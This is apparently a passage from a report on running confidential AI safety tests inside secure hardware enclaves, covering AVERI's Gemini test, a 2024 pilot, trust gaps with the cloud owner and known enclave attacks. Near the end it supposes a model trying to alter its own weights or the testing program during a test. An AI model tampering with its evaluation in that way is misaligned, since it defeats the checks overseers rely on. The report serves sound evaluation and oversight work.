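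Singapore's institute then used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues do not describe this test further.

The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor, which encrypted the main memory, and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with its own 80 gigabytes of memory. The H100 can also work as part of an enclave. The paper gives the slowdown from encryption as under 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the H100, and was not measured on Gemini. At 5%, a one-hour test would take 63 minutes, so the slowdown would be tolerable even if the true figure were several times higher.

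Neither test's score nor the number of prompts appears in the paper, Google DeepMind's announcements or OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The paper also gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. These accounts show that the arrangement worked technically, but not how Gemini behaved. That is acceptable for a first trial of a method. Still, publishing an overall score would not have revealed any prompts, and it would have shown whether Google was willing to see an unflattering result published.

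### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined had tried the method two years earlier with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five entries from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions, stood in for the institute's private tests.

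| | 2024 pilot | 2026 test with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five from a public dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, number not given |
| Cloud company | Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions | Google, the model's owner |
| Processors | AMD, with an NVIDIA H100 | Intel, with an NVIDIA H100 |
| Code that runs the model | Fully visible to the tester | Partly hidden |
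| Main published result | Time taken | A description of the method |

The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare, approve and run, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The total does not include the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part.

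Trask and colleagues report the same bottleneck in 2026. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, though the researchers do not report how long either took. In both years, the researchers wanted something like a web browser's padlock symbol, which shows that a connection is secure without users having to study the certificates. Standard contracts would probably help as much, because a symbol like this cannot establish who may publish what.

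### What AVERI had to take on trust

The 2026 test fell short of the full design in several ways, all of which increased AVERI's dependence on Google. The most serious was that AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Gemini uses some of Google's own operations in place of the public ones, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering work. The automatic check, which was meant to show that hidden code could not leak the questions, could not cover those operations either. Google told AVERI about the gap, and AVERI accepted it.

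Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The operating system's source code is public, and outsiders have validated its build process, but nobody else can reproduce the individual builds because Google adds private signing keys to them. AVERI could therefore compare the fingerprints with Google's published values, but could not recreate the fingerprints itself.

Google owned the model under test and also ran the cloud. The security argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company and the chipmaker will not conspire against the customer. That assumption is easier to accept when the cloud company has no interest in the data, but Google had a possible motive to see the questions. In 2024 Microsoft had hosted the enclave for Anthropic and the British institute. A similar arrangement would have given AVERI stronger protection, but Google would have had to trust a competitor's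 cloud with its weights and might have refused.

Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. Google could not have seen them without deliberately defeating its own safeguards. This is still an improvement on query access, where an ordinary log file or one engineer's mistake could put the questions into training data. Such accidents are probably more common than deliberate fraud by a large company, and the test offered good protection against them.

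An enclave also does not prove that the model inside is the one customers use. Attestation covers the software, but the owner loads the weights separately. Google could in principle have supplied a version tuned specially for the test, and AVERI had no way to examine it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about its design. An enclave could strengthen this by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, but customers would also need a way to check that the model they use has the same fingerprint.

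### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* mentions side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes, and fault injection, in which an attacker makes the hardware malfunction. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running safety tests in enclaves, mentions a third, memory aliasing, which tricks a processor into treating one piece of memory as two.

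Chipmakers fix many of these flaws with new firmware. The attestation report shows which version a machine is running, so a tester can refuse to send questions to a machine whose firmware has a known flaw. This works only for flaws that somebody has found and disclosed.

Attacks by someone who can physically reach the machine are harder to fix. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that fairly cheap equipment attached to a server's memory could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. Both companies replied that their products are not meant to protect against such physical attacks. That is reasonable for customers who trust their cloud company's buildings and staff, but it is a bigger problem in a double-blind test, where the party with access to the machine may be the one whose model is being tested. Running the test in an independent data centre would reduce this risk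 more than better software would.

### Larger models and deeper tests

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is small by Google's standards and ran on one graphics processor. A trillion-parameter model, with a terabyte of weights, would need at least 13 H100s, all in enclaves and with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as the next step, so the method has yet to be shown on the models that governments worry about most.

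Enclaves could also let testers study a model's internal workings. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a design by Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. An auditor would record some of the model's internal signals and alter them to see how its behaviour changed, while controls on outgoing data kept the weights in the enclave. Owners rarely give outsiders this kind of access. The controls would have to be stricter than in a question-and-answer test because internal signals reveal more about a model than its replies do.

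Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could make tests of hacking ability safer. If a model tried to change its own weights or the testing program, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. They present this as speculation, and the attestation they describe would not be enough to do it, because the machine takes the fingerprints while the software loads. They warn that someone could change the code afterwards, so stopping a model during a test would require continuous checks.

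Medicine may be an easier place to start, because the models are often smaller and the law already restricts who can see the data. MLCommons' MedPerf platform tests medical AI on patient records that stay with the hospitals. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that the two organisations launched a version in August 2026 that runs in enclaves and also hides the model's code. The developer of a system that reads brain scans could then have it tested on real patients' images without giving the hospital a copy of the system.

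NIST also plans to use PySyft in a collaboration with OpenMined on tests that involve sensitive data. It has not said that its AITE programme will use enclaves. If the programme does use them, NIST could run them on its own computers, so the company under test would have no physical access to the machine holding the questions.
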